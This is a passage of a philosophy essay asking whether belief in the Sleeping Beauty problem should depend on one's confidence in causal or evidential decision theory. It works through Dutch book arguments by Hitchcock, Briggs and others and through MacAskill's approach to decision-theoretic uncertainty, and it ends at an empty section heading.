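# Whether beliefs should depend on one's confidence in causal or evidential decision theory

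## The objection and the ideas behind it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that bears on the choice. Its two main versions are causal decision theory (CDT), which recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, and evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on its being chosen. EDT therefore counts what an act is evidence of as well as what it causes. On the usual picture, an agent first works out how likely the various possibilities are and then applies her decision theory to them. Some arguments reverse this order for evidence about who, where or when one is. They imply that if two people know exactly the same things about the toss of a fair coin, the one who follows CDT should assign heads a probability of one third and the one who follows EDT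 should assign it one half.

This is awkward for someone who is unsure which theory is right. Her credence in heads (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) apparently has to fall somewhere between a third and a half, and to change whenever her confidence in the theories changes. Her weight on EDT, p, is the share of her confidence that goes to EDT, and the remaining 1 − p goes to CDT. In the following sections, "tracking" means setting one's credence about the world according to p.

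In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2024) finds it hard to take seriously the idea that beliefs should depend on one's confidence in EDT or CDT. Anthropic updating means changing one's credence in a hypothesis about the world according to how common one's present evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Critics had argued that followers of EDT who update in this way make foolish bets. DiGiovanni replies that he is not certain of EDT, and guesses that his readers are not either. The natural answer for someone with this uncertainty is to refrain from updating insofar as she endorses EDT and to update insofar as she endorses CDT, which he calls "a bizarrely ad hoc approach to forming my beliefs". How much she updates would have to exactly complement how much she thinks correlations she does not cause should count when she acts. He can think of no other domain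 where it makes sense for beliefs to "track my normative uncertainty like this". He adds that the critics' arguments also depend on whether the agent cares about what happens to others in her position, so a selfish person and an altruist would have to form their beliefs differently too.

In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009), the philosopher Ray Briggs reached the conclusion that DiGiovanni would mock fifteen years later. Briggs concedes that the claim "might seem bizarre" and asks why a view about how to choose should influence a belief about a coin. Briggs answers that the standard reasons for having numerical degrees of belief at all are nearly always partly practical, so belief already had a practical element. Both authors think the dependence looks strange, but Briggs accepts it and DiGiovanni does not.

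### Credence and its revision

The standard rule for revising credences is conditionalization. After learning some evidence E, an agent's new credence in a hypothesis H should equal her old credence in H given E:

new Cr(H) = Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) ÷ Cr(E)

Someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number raises her credence in a six from 1/6 to 1/3, because 1/6 divided by 1/2 is 1/3.

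Only the old credences and the evidence enter the formula, so two people who start with the same credences and learn the same thing must finish with the same credences, whatever they think about decision theory. This is why tracking looks strange. Briggs points out two gaps in the rule. A person who forgets something cannot reach her new credences by conditionalizing, because she was certain of it before and conditionalizing never lowers a credence of 1. And if she learns something to which she had given credence 0, the formula divides by zero. The second problem arises often for anyone who keeps track of the time.

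### Two ways of weighing an act

Followers of both theories evaluate an act by listing the states the world might be in, taking the utility of performing the act in each state, and averaging. They differ over the weights in the average. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, sets out several versions of each theory, and the simplest to compare are these:

EDT: value of A = the sum, over all states S, of Cr(S | A) × U(A and S)

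CDT: value of A = the sum, over all states S, of Cr(S) × U(A and S)

Here U is utility, and Cr(S | A) is the agent's credence in S given that she does A. In the CDT formula, the states must be ones that the act does not causally influence.

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. An agent faces a transparent box containing £1,000 and a closed blue box. She may take the blue box alone or take both. The night before, a demon scanned her brain and predicted her choice. It put £1,000,000 in the blue box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. Suppose the agent cares only about money and is 95 per cent confident that the prediction is correct.

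| | £1,000,000 in the blue box | Blue box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the blue box only | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

A follower of EDT uses credences that depend on the act. If she takes only the blue box, her credence that it contains the million should be 0.95, so the act is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. If she takes both boxes, that credence drops to 0.05, and the act is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. She therefore takes only the blue box. A follower of CDT reasons that the demon has already filled the blue box or left it empty, and that nothing she does now can change this. Let q be her credence that the million is there. Taking only the blue box is worth 1,000,000q, and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is worth £1,000 more whatever q is, so she takes both.

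The two sides can agree about every payoff and about how reliable the demon is. They disagree about whether a correlation that the act does not cause should count in favour of the act. Defenders of taking one box observe that people who do so almost always leave with a million, while those who take both almost always leave with a thousand. Defenders of taking both imagine a friend who has seen inside the blue box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise taking both, so the agent can follow her advice without hearing it. Schwarz reports that the debate has lasted more than fifty years, with no consensus in sight.

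Correlations of this kind can also arise without a demon, as in Schwarz's other example, a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each decide whether to confess. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever her partner does, so a follower of CDT confesses. But suppose the partner resembles her so closely that she is 80 per cent confident they will choose alike. A follower of EDT then stays silent, because she expects to serve 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 years if she confesses. The more alike two deciders are, the more one's choice reveals about the other's. In the cases that cause trouble for belief, the resemblance is as close as it could be, because the other decider is the same person on another day.

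### Being unsure what rationality requires

A woman in front of the demon's boxes may be unsure whether the blue one is full. This is uncertainty about a fact, and she could resolve it by looking inside. She may also be unsure whether to take one box or two, even though she knows the payoffs and the demon's record. Examining the boxes more closely would not resolve this, because she is unsure what she ought to do given the facts she has. This is called normative uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* makes the same distinction within ethics, between uncertainty about fundamental moral principles and uncertainty about the morally relevant facts.

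Doubt between CDT and EDT is normative uncertainty, and MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) treat it that way in *The Evidentialist's Wager*. They assume that most decision theorists favour CDT, but think that nobody should be close to certain of it while well-informed people still defend EDT. They argue that an agent who is unsure should hedge. In one of their examples, the closed box holds either a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease or nothing, depending on the prediction, and the open box holds a stick of gum. Only the gum is at stake if CDT is right, but a million lives are at stake if EDT is right. They therefore think that even someone who leans towards CDT should take only the closed box.

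Other philosophers reject hedging. In the parallel debate about moral principles, some hold that what a person ought to do depends on the correct principles and her beliefs about the facts, not on her doubts about the principles. But this dispute is about action. Hedging between CDT and EDT changes what an agent does when faced with the boxes, but it need not change her opinion of the demon's accuracy. Tracking differs because it would have her normative uncertainty alter her opinion about a matter of fact.

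### Knowing the world without knowing one's place in it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* introduces the subject with the philosopher John Perry's story about Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the library at Stanford. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. In Briggs's version, an oracle wrote the biography, and it says that Lingens is in aisle five on the sixth floor on October 1, 1977. Lingens may believe every word and still have no idea which way to walk, because he doesn't know that he is Lingens or that today is October 1.

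Self-locating evidence is information about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. To represent it, philosophers distinguish between places within a possible world as well as between worlds. A possible world is one complete way things might be, at least in the respects that matter for the problem. A place is a particular person at a particular time, and a world may contain several places where one might be.

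Ignorance about oneself requires this machinery only when a single world contains two or more places that Lingens, for example, cannot tell apart. Even with a complete description of such a world, he would not know which place was his. If he were sure that exactly one person was lost in the library, however, finding out who he was would amount to finding out who was lost, which is an ordinary fact about the world.

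Conditionalization does not work well for self-locating evidence. Briggs borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Meacham in which someone believes that it is noon, glances at the clock, and sees that it is 12:01. Her new evidence contradicts what she believed a moment ago, so the formula cannot be applied, even though only the time has changed. On his blog, Schwarz calls the standard rule "clearly inadequate" for credences about one's own location. These cases need a further rule, and philosophers disagree about which one.

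### Bets that guarantee a loss

We can test a rule for belief by asking how someone who followed it would bet. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent on its own, which together guarantee her a loss. Suppose a woman has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. She values a ticket that pays $10 if it rains at $6, and does the same for a ticket that pays $10 if it stays dry, so she will gladly buy each for $5.90. She spends $11.80 and collects $10 whatever the weather. Many philosophers take a guaranteed loss like this as a sign that something is wrong with the credences themselves, which here add up to more than 1. If some of the bets are made before the agent receives a piece of evidence and some after, a Dutch book can also count against the way she changes her credences.

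A guaranteed loss is not evidence that an agent's credences are irrational if she did not know how the seller arranged the bets. Briggs illustrates this with a sensible person whose credence in rain is 1/2 and who regards $5 as a fair price for either a ticket on rain or a ticket on no rain. A bookmaker sells her the rain ticket only if it is going to stay dry, and the other ticket only if it is going to rain. She loses $5 every time, but not because her credences are irrational. She would have refused to buy if she had known the scheme. So a set of bets counts as a Dutch book only if the agent would accept each of them while fully informed about the set-up. The arrangement has to match what she expects, whether or not the bookmaker knows more than she does or means to cheat her. This condition is easy to break by accident when the number of bets on offer depends on what the agent is betting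 about.

### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known problem about self-locating evidence, which the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2000, has that feature. On Sunday, researchers explain their plan to Beauty and then put her to sleep. They will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each awakening, they will give her a drug that makes her forget it and put her back to sleep. Every possible awakening would look the same to her, so when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. What should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

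Elga answered a third, and David Lewis replied the following year that the answer is a half. The two camps, called thirders and halfers, divide Beauty's credence among her possible situations as follows.

| Situation on waking | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Briggs turns each answer into a general rule. Let B(W) be the credence that an agent would give to a world W on the strength of everything she knows about what the world is like, leaving aside any question of her own location in it. Evidence still affects B(W) through conditionalization: if nobody in W has the evidence she now has, B(W) is zero. Let N(W) be the number of places in W where, for all she knows, she might be. Then her actual credence in W should be, according to the

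Halfer Rule: Cr(W) = B(W)

Thirder Rule: Cr(W) = B(W) × N(W) ÷ the sum, over all worlds V, of B(V) × N(V)

For Beauty, B is 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails, while N is 1 for heads and 2 for tails. The Halfer Rule leaves heads at 1/2. The Thirder Rule gives (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2), which is 1/3. The gap between the two answers grows with the number of awakenings on tails. If tails meant a hundred awakenings, the Thirder Rule would give a credence of 1/101 in heads, and the Halfer Rule would still give 1/2.

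Neither rule determines how to divide the credence in a world among the places inside it. The table divides it equally, following Elga's separate principle that places one cannot tell apart within the same world deserve equal credence. The rules also agree whenever each remaining world has only one place where one might be. For example, if the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday, both rules put her credence in heads at 1/2. Lewis thought that it should then rise to 2/3, so the Halfer Rule is not quite his view, although both give 1/2 when she first wakes.

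In anthropics, the study of what one can infer from one's own existence and position, the same two rules have other names. The Thirder Rule corresponds to the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which DiGiovanni describes as updating towards a world in proportion to how common observations of one's evidence are in it. The Halfer Rule corresponds to one form of the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). A believer in SSA treats herself as a random member of some group of observers, her reference class, and asks what fraction of the group would have her evidence. In the form that matches the Halfer Rule, the class contains only observers with exactly her present evidence. The fraction is then 1 in every world where anyone has that evidence, so the evidence only eliminates the worlds where nobody has it. Anthropic updating in DiGiovanni's sense includes SIA and SSA with a larger reference class, but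 not the Halfer Rule.

### What the objection leaves open

Neither rule refers to choice, and B(W) and N(W) are the same numbers for followers of CDT and EDT, so one may ask whether belief should depend on decision theory at all. Briggs argues that it should, because a follower of CDT who uses the Halfer Rule is open to a Dutch book, and so is a follower of EDT who uses the Thirder Rule. The argument assumes that a way of forming beliefs is at fault if it leads to such bets. DiGiovanni rejects this premise as part of a wider defence of anthropic updating, and anyone who also rejects it has no reason to make their beliefs depend on their confidence in CDT or EDT.

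If the link does hold, the dependence may still be no different from ordinary updating. A juror's credence that the defendant is guilty depends on her trust in the chief witness, and nobody finds that odd. DiGiovanni's charge that tracking is ad hoc requires a relevant difference between the juror's trust in the witness and a person's weight on EDT. It would also help to know how much tracking would change people's beliefs, since a rule that moved a credence by a hundredth would be easier to accept than one that moved it from near certainty to doubt.

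Those who find the dependence absurd disagree about which assumption to reject. DiGiovanni concludes that an agent may keep updating anthropically however much weight she gives EDT. A commenter on his essay agreed that the dependence was bizarre but thought it counted against anthropic updating, EDT, or both. Briggs, by contrast, keeps the argument from bets and accepts that what one should believe about the coin depends on which decision theory is right.

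## Sleeping Beauty and the bets that tie belief to decision theory

The argument for linking belief to decision theory uses two sets of bets, one against halfers who follow CDT and one against thirders who follow EDT. In both, a bookmaker offers Beauty one bet on Sunday evening and another each time she wakes.

### Hitchcock's bets against halfers

Christopher Hitchcock devised the bets against halfers in *Beauty and the Bets* (2004). The table gives the payoffs as Briggs states them, where ε is a small sum, say ten cents, that makes each bet slightly better than fair to someone with the right credences.

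| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −$15 + 2ε | +$15 + ε |
| Bet at each awakening | +$10 + ε | −$10 + ε |
| Number of awakenings | 1 | 2 |
| Total | −$5 + 3ε | −$5 + 3ε |

On Sunday everyone agrees that heads has a probability of 1/2, so the first bet is worth 3ε/2 and Beauty accepts it. If her credence in heads is still 1/2 when she wakes, the second bet looks worth ε, so she accepts that too. On heads, she loses almost $15 on the first bet and wins a little over $10 on the second. On tails, she wins a little over $15 on the first bet but loses almost $10 on the second each of the two times she wakes. If ε is ten cents, she ends up $4.70 poorer either way. A thirder who bets in line with her credences avoids this loss because she values the waking bet at about 10/3 − 20/3, or −$3.33, and turns it down.

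Hitchcock prevents the bookmaker from accidentally misleading Beauty by giving him the same drug and having him sleep and wake when she does. The bookmaker then doesn't know which awakening it is and has to offer the same bet every time.

An earlier attempt to trap thirders shows why the precaution matters. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed selling Beauty a Sunday bet that wins about $15 on heads and loses about $15 on tails, then a Monday bet that loses about $20 on heads and wins about $10 on tails. She seems to lose about $5 either way. But if she knows the bookmaker comes only on Monday, she learns from his arrival that it is Monday, so her credence in heads becomes 1/2 and she refuses the second bet. If he comes at every awakening, she wins the second bet twice on tails and finishes about $5 ahead. She is sure to lose only if she expects him at every awakening and he comes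 just once, in which case her false belief about the bookmaker causes the loss.

### One choice made twice

Hitchcock's bets don't have that defect, but they work only if a halfer accepts the waking bet. Frank Arntzenius had already considered a version of the argument in *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty* (2002), and observed that a halfer will accept this bet only if she follows CDT.

Suppose that Beauty is a halfer who follows EDT. On Monday and Tuesday she has the same beliefs and desires and the same way of making up her mind, so she can be sure that whatever she decides now she also decides on the other day, if there is one. Accepting the bet is therefore evidence that, if the coin landed tails, she accepts it twice. Its value to her is

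1/2 × (10 + ε) + 1/2 × 2 × (−10 + ε) = −5 + 3ε/2.

Refusing is worth nothing, so she refuses.

A halfer who follows CDT knows just as well that her two choices will match. But she cannot bring about the other choice by making this one. Let t be her credence that the coin landed tails and that she accepts on the other day. Then

accepting is worth 1/2 × (10 + ε) + 1/2 × (−10 + ε) + t × (−10 + ε),

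refusing is worth t × (−10 + ε).

The last term is the same in both lines, so accepting is better by ε whatever t is, just as taking both of the demon's boxes is better by £1,000 however likely the million is to be there. She therefore accepts, on both days if she is woken twice, and Hitchcock's Dutch book guarantees her a loss.

### Briggs's bets against thirders

EDT solves a problem for the halfer but creates one for the thirder. In a thesis chapter that was also published separately in 2010, Briggs gives a set of bets that a thirder who follows EDT will accept.

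| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$15 + 2ε | −$15 + ε |
| Bet at each awakening | −$20 + ε | +$5 + ε |
| Number of awakenings | 1 | 2 |
| Total | −$5 + 3ε | −$5 + 3ε |

The Sunday bet is again worth 3ε/2. When Beauty wakes, she gives tails a credence of 2/3 and expects to win twice if tails is true. The waking bet is worth

1/3 × (−20 + ε) + 2/3 × 2 × (5 + ε) = 5ε/3,

which is also the figure in DiGiovanni's notes to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. She accepts, and loses about $5 however the coin lands. The trouble is that the second awakening enters her calculation twice. It has already raised her credence in tails from 1/2 to 2/3, and it then doubles what she expects to win on tails. A thirder who follows CDT counts it only in her credence. She values the bet at −$3.33 + ε and refuses.

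The next table gives the value of each waking bet to each kind of agent. An agent accepts a bet when its value to her is positive. The final column gives the credence in heads that a follower of CDT would need to bet the same way as that agent.

| | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet | Bets as if heads had probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, credence 1/2 | ε | −$7.50 + ε | 1/2 |
| CDT, credence 1/3 | −$3.33 + ε | −$3.33 + ε | 1/3 |
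| EDT, credence 1/2 | −$5 + 3ε/2 | −$5 + 3ε/2 | 1/3 |
| EDT, credence 1/3 | −$10 + 5ε/3 | 5ε/3 | 1/5 |

The discrepancy grows quickly with the number of awakenings. If tails meant a hundred awakenings, a thirder who followed EDT would have a credence of 1/101 in heads but would bet as if it were 1/10,001.

The common claim that thirders are safe from Dutch books therefore needs qualifying, because a credence of 1/3 protects a thirder from Briggs's bets if she follows CDT but not if she follows EDT. *The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2025), for example, which argues for thirding from the growth of a bettor's wealth, calls the position "impervious to Dutch books". Silvia Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that thirders are safe because their answer satisfies the standard principles of rational updating once one represents the problem correctly.

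### Why the other two combinations are safe

So far the argument shows only that two of the four combinations are vulnerable to Dutch books. Briggs also proves the converse, that CDT followers who use the Thirder Rule and EDT followers who use the Halfer Rule are immune. The proof first shows that both bet at the same odds, and then that no Dutch book can be made against anyone who bets at those odds.

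Suppose a bet offered at each waking pays x on heads and y on tails. Accepting it every time yields x in total on heads and 2y on tails, so the expected total, judged on Sunday, is x/2 + y. Betting at thirder odds means accepting such a bet exactly when this total is positive. A thirder who follows CDT values the bet at x/3 + 2y/3, which is two thirds of the Sunday figure and so is positive in the same cases. A halfer who follows EDT values it at x/2 + 1/2 × 2y, which equals the Sunday figure. The two therefore accept exactly the same bets, even though they disagree about the probability of heads and about decision theory.

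This makes them safe because every bet they accept, whether on Sunday or on waking, adds a positive amount to their expected total as judged on Sunday. All the bets together therefore have a positive expected value. A total that was negative on both heads and tails would have a negative expected value, so no collection of bets they accept can lose both ways.

Briggs's general proof covers any finite number of worlds, and evidence that rules some of them out. In the notation of the Thirder Rule, where N(W) counts the places in W where the agent might be, a bet paying X(W) at each of those places meets thirder odds when

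the sum, over all worlds W, of B(W) × N(W) × X(W) is greater than 0.

N(W) affects the odds through the credence under CDT with the Thirder Rule, and through the payoff under EDT with the Halfer Rule, where accepting once means accepting N(W) times. To show that these odds are safe, Briggs imagines a second agent who bets only once in each world, for stakes scaled up by the expected number of places. Paul Teller had proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against such an agent if she updates by conditionalization. Since a Dutch book against the first agent would yield one against the second, the first agent is immune too.

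The proof relies on three assumptions. Beauty must be certain that she bets the same way at all awakenings she cannot tell apart. Whether she accepts or refuses a bet must give her no evidence about how the coin landed. And a bet must bring her nothing except its stated payoff. Briggs regards the third assumption as part of what a bet is, and notes that bets which are themselves evidence about the outcome cause trouble for all Dutch book arguments.

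The assumption about matching choices is more demanding. Suppose a halfer who follows EDT thinks that accepting now makes it only 80 percentage points more likely that she accepts on the other day. She then values a waking bet that wins $19 on heads and loses $10 on tails at 9.50 − 1/2 × 10 × 1.8, or 50 cents, so she takes it and is no longer betting at thirder odds. If she does in fact choose alike on both days, her expected total, judged on Sunday, is 9.50 − 10, or −50 cents. Certainty that her choices match is plausible when the awakenings are exactly alike, but irrelevant differences, such as the colour of the room, can break the link between matching choices and matching evidence.

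EDT also fails to protect halfers who, like Lewis, would raise their credence in heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. Kai Draper and Joel Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, have doubts about Hitchcock's argument and offer a different one for 1/3. As Briggs describes them, their bets exploit this increase in credence. For example, suppose that on Sunday Beauty accepts an even $7 bet on tails, with a few cents added in her favor. On Monday the researchers tell her what day it is, and the bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $9 on tails. At a credence of 2/3 in heads, this bet is worth 33 cents to her, but the two bets together lose about $2 however the coin lands. She makes the second bet only once, so CDT and EDT recommend the same choice. The Halfer Rule avoids the loss because it leaves her credence in heads at 1/2 on Monday, so she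 refuses the second bet.

Theodore Korzukhin's *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) presents a more serious challenge: a Dutch book against thirders who follow CDT in a generalized version of Sleeping Beauty. If it succeeds, thirders are vulnerable whichever theory they follow, which Korzukhin notes is a reason to be a halfer regardless of which decision theory is right. Combined with Hitchcock's bets, it is also an argument against CDT, since followers of CDT can be Dutch-booked whether they are halfers or thirders. Korzukhin blames CDT for letting the values of outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence her choice. Either conclusion would undermine tracking, which needs each theory to have a credence that protects its followers from Dutch books.

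### Whether the loss is a fault in belief

Even in the original problem, a sure loss may not show that anything is wrong with the loser's credences. Schwarz argues this for Hitchcock's victim in a 2008 blog post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. He compares her with a player in a two-person game in which each player has a closed box. A fair coin has determined whether both boxes contain $60 or both are empty. A player who opens her box keeps any money in it but pays $40 for each empty box that either player opens. Her expected winnings are as follows.

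| | Other player opens | Other player does not open |
|---|---|---|
| She opens | −$10 | +$10 |
| She does not open | −$20 | $0 |

Opening the box is always $10 better than keeping it shut, so a follower of CDT opens hers. But if the other player is her clone and reasons as she does, both open and each expects to lose $10. Before they choose, someone offers her a ticket that costs $65 and pays $140 if the boxes are empty. The ticket is a good buy, but once she buys it and opens her box, she is certain to lose $5. Schwarz holds that she has done nothing irrational and does badly because she has the bad luck to be playing against a follower of CDT. Given what her clone does, she would have expected to lose $15 if she had kept her box shut.

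If Beauty's waking bet costs $40 and pays $100 on heads, it has the same payoffs as the clone case, with her other awakening in place of the clone. Schwarz concludes that a halfer who follows CDT should take the bet and accept the loss. A reader objected that Beauty, unlike the clones, is a single person throwing away her own money. Schwarz replied that she still controls only what she does now, and that if the payoffs are the same, it doesn't matter who makes the other choice.

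The comparison weakens Briggs's argument more than it weakens the halfer's position. A follower of CDT in the box game would avoid the loss if her credence in heads were 1/3, because opening would then look worth 20 − 26.67, or −$6.67, and both clones would leave their boxes shut. But nobody would advise her to adopt that credence, since the coin is fair, there are two players however it lands, and even the Thirder Rule gives heads 1/2. The game falls outside Briggs's proof, because each player's choice also affects the other's winnings. Still, it shows that an agent can have no reason to hold the belief that would save her from a sure loss.

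One could reply that people already disagree about the credence in Sleeping Beauty, unlike in the box game, and that avoiding a loss may settle a question the evidence leaves open. This gives the bets a more modest role, but the argument then works only if there is no better reason for either answer, and thirders and halfers both deny that.

### Betting at odds one does not believe

Some philosophers conclude instead from Hitchcock's bets that Beauty should bet as if heads had a probability of 1/3 but still believe that it is 1/2. Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb (2006), in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, agree with Hitchcock that only those odds protect her. But they deny that her credence should match them, because whether one of the bets is offered depends on the coin toss she is betting on.

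In their simplest example, a bookmaker tosses a fair coin and then offers you an even bet on heads. All the money on the table is real if the coin landed tails and worthless forgery if it landed heads, but neither of you can tell which. You have learned nothing about the coin, so your credence in heads should stay at 1/2. You should still refuse the bet, because you can lose real money but win only fake money.

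A second example is closer to Beauty's situation. On tails you get two real offers of an even bet on heads, one after the other. On heads you get one real offer and hallucinate another, in an order you do not know. Bradley and Leitgeb give each of the four possible situations a credence of 1/4. If the stake is s, accepting is worth

1/4 × (−s) + 1/4 × (−s) + 1/4 × s + 1/4 × 0 = −s/4.

Your credence in heads is 1/2, but an even bet on heads is a bad one. They think this case is very similar to Sleeping Beauty. The only changes needed are to replace the hallucination with dreamless sleep and to add amnesia, so that a second offer does not reveal how the coin landed.

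The two examples show that betting odds and credences can differ, and followers of CDT and EDT would agree about both. The last step is less secure. In the hallucination case, half of your credence in heads belongs to a situation where the bet is worth nothing, whereas Beauty knows that she is awake and the bet is real. If you could also rule out the hallucination and rescaled the three remaining credences, heads would get 1/3, which is the thirder's answer. If instead you kept heads at 1/2 and gave all of it to the real bet, accepting would be worth s/2 − s/2, or zero, and a follower of CDT would accept if offered a few extra cents. Bradley and Leitgeb reach a negative value for Beauty by adding the expected value of a fair Monday bet to that of a losing Tuesday bet. This is sensible for judging the series on Sunday, or for someone who treats her present choice as settling both bets, but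 a halfer who follows CDT does neither when she wakes. Draper and Pust also find the criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing.

In *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Owen Rees argues instead that the divergence arises when a person does not know which of several positions in a world she occupies and may occupy more than one of them in turn. He notes that Beauty has a 1/2 chance of going through each of her three possible awakenings, and that these chances add up to 1.5, her expected number of awakenings. Her bets have to reflect that total, whereas her credences about where she is now must add up to 1.

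Rees tests this with a variant of a story about Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the Moon. He learns that scientists may have built a brain in a vat with experiences exactly like his, and that they will torture it if he goes ahead. Suppose there is an even chance that the brain works. Like Beauty, Dr. Evil then has two possible worlds to consider, one with a single position he might occupy and one with two. But he will never be first the man and then the brain, and Rees concludes that Dr. Evil's betting odds match his credences. Beauty's odds and credences differ because on tails she will have lived through both days and paid for both bets.

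The same divergence can affect a group. In a puzzle by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, three people each wear a hat that is black or white at random. The chance that the hats are not all one colour is 3/4, so in the dark they will pay £3 for a ticket that returns £4 if the hats differ. When the lights go on, at least one person always sees two matching hats. Whether the hats differ now depends on the colour of her own, so her credence that they do falls to 1/2, and she will sell the ticket back for £2. The group loses £1 every time. A credence of 1/2 is right for anyone who sees two matching hats, so the mistake is in the bet. When all the hats match, all three people offer to sell but only one can, so each offer is more likely to go through when the hats differ, which is when selling is a mistake. Given that her offer goes through, the chance that the hats differ is 3/4 again.

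The odds a person will accept can differ from her credences for more ordinary reasons too. Rees mentions that the bookmaker William Hill reportedly took £119 in bets, at a million to one, that the Large Hadron Collider would end the world. No sensible person would want that bet at any odds, however likely she thought the disaster was, because she could never collect.

Briggs accepts the general point. A halfer who follows EDT believes one half and bets at one third, and Briggs's proof depends on this. But a halfer who follows CDT cannot simply adopt the safer odds, because she calculates that the waking bet has a positive expected value, and under CDT she should take it. She can keep her credence only by accepting the loss, as Schwarz advises, or by not following CDT when she bets. Briggs instead keeps CDT and changes the credence. Rees considers basing decision theory on betting odds rather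 than credences, but finds problems with both foundations.

### Practical reasons for belief

Choosing a credence so that one's decision theory will produce good bets seems to confuse two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality concerns how well one's beliefs fit the evidence, and practical rationality concerns how well one's acts serve one's ends. Briggs admits to mixing the two, and replies "I'm in good company". The standard Dutch book argument that credences should obey the laws of probability is itself about avoiding losing money. Other arguments derive credences from conditions on a person's preferences, and preferences are a practical matter. Even arguments from the accuracy of beliefs, which Briggs uses to derive the same pairing of rules and theories, need some view about the best means to an end.

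This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that practical considerations can never bear on how one ought to believe, but it does not go far enough to support the conclusion. The woman whose credences in rain and in no rain are both 0.6 buys both tickets and loses money whether she follows CDT or EDT, because buying one ticket is no evidence about the weather and does not alter what the other pays. The argument uses a practical premise that both theories share, so they agree that her credences should add up to 1. A credence in heads of either 1/3 or 1/2 meets this requirement if the credence in tails makes up the rest. The general argument for coherence therefore gives no reason to prefer one to the other, let alone to prefer 1/3 for some people and 1/2 for others.

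Briggs adds the requirement that credence and decision theory together produce thirder odds. Followers of EDT already count the second awakening when valuing a bet, so they must leave it out of their credence, whereas followers of CDT must include it in their credence because they do not count it in the bet's value. One can accept that coherence has a practical justification without accepting that belief should make up for what a theory of choice leaves out.

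Tying belief more closely to betting would not help. Rees describes an older tradition, associated with Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, on which a person's betting odds fix her credences. On that view, a follower of CDT and a follower of EDT who both bet at thirder odds both have credence 1/3 in heads, so their credences do not differ with their decision theories. Briggs needs credences to be separate enough from betting odds that someone can believe one half while betting at one third, yet so closely tied to betting that a sure loss is a reason to change them. The position is consistent, but once credences and odds are separate, a follower of CDT who loses money by betting on a credence of 1/2 can ask why she should revise that credence when she could blame her decision theory instead.

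## What an undecided agent would have to believe

Briggs pairs CDT with a credence of 1/3 in heads and EDT with a credence of 1/2, which suits people who have settled on one theory. Suppose instead that Beauty wakes with weight p on EDT and 1 − p on CDT. The credence that would protect her from a sure loss depends on which bets she accepts. When the theories disagree about a bet, whether she accepts it depends on how she settles the disagreement.

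### Choosing with two theories in mind

One method is to work out what an act is worth under each theory and then average the two figures, weighting each by her confidence in the theory. MacAskill and colleagues call the result the act's meta expected value:

MEV(A) = p × EEV(A) + (1 − p) × CEV(A)

Here EEV is the expected value of A as EDT calculates it, and CEV is its expected value as CDT calculates it. MacAskill (2016) introduced the method in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, and thought that accounting for uncertainty about decision theory gave strong new reasons to prefer CDT. The later paper uses the method to argue that altruists should usually act as EDT recommends, even if they think CDT is probably right.

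The main rival is My Favourite Theory, the policy of acting on whichever theory one finds most credible and ignoring the other. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue against it and in favour of averaging wherever averaging is possible. A variant of Newcomb's problem shows the difference. The open box holds $980,000. The closed box holds $1 million or nothing, depending on a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. Under EDT, taking one box and taking both are each worth $990,000. Under CDT, taking both is better by $980,000. If someone is 90 per cent confident in EDT, My Favourite Theory gives her no reason to prefer either option, even though CDT gives her a large reason to take both boxes and EDT gives her no reason not to.

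She could use CDT to break the tie. But if the open box held $970,000 instead, taking only the closed box would be $10,000 better under EDT and $970,000 worse under CDT. She would still take only the closed box under My Favourite Theory, but she would take both under averaging, because 10 per cent of $970,000 is much more than 90 per cent of $10,000.

MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct and costs $5 to read. Lives depend on the reader's next choice. According to each theory, buying the book first is worse than immediately doing what that theory recommends, so if people should simply follow the correct theory, the reader shouldn't buy the book. But refusing to spend the $5 seems reckless, which suggests that doubts about the theories should affect the decision.

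But hedging is also a view about how to choose, so an agent can be unsure about it too. Someone unsure whether to average or to follow her favourite theory needs a third-order rule for deciding between those policies, then a fourth-order rule, and so on. The paper calls this a major challenge and assumes it has some solution.

### Putting the theories on one scale

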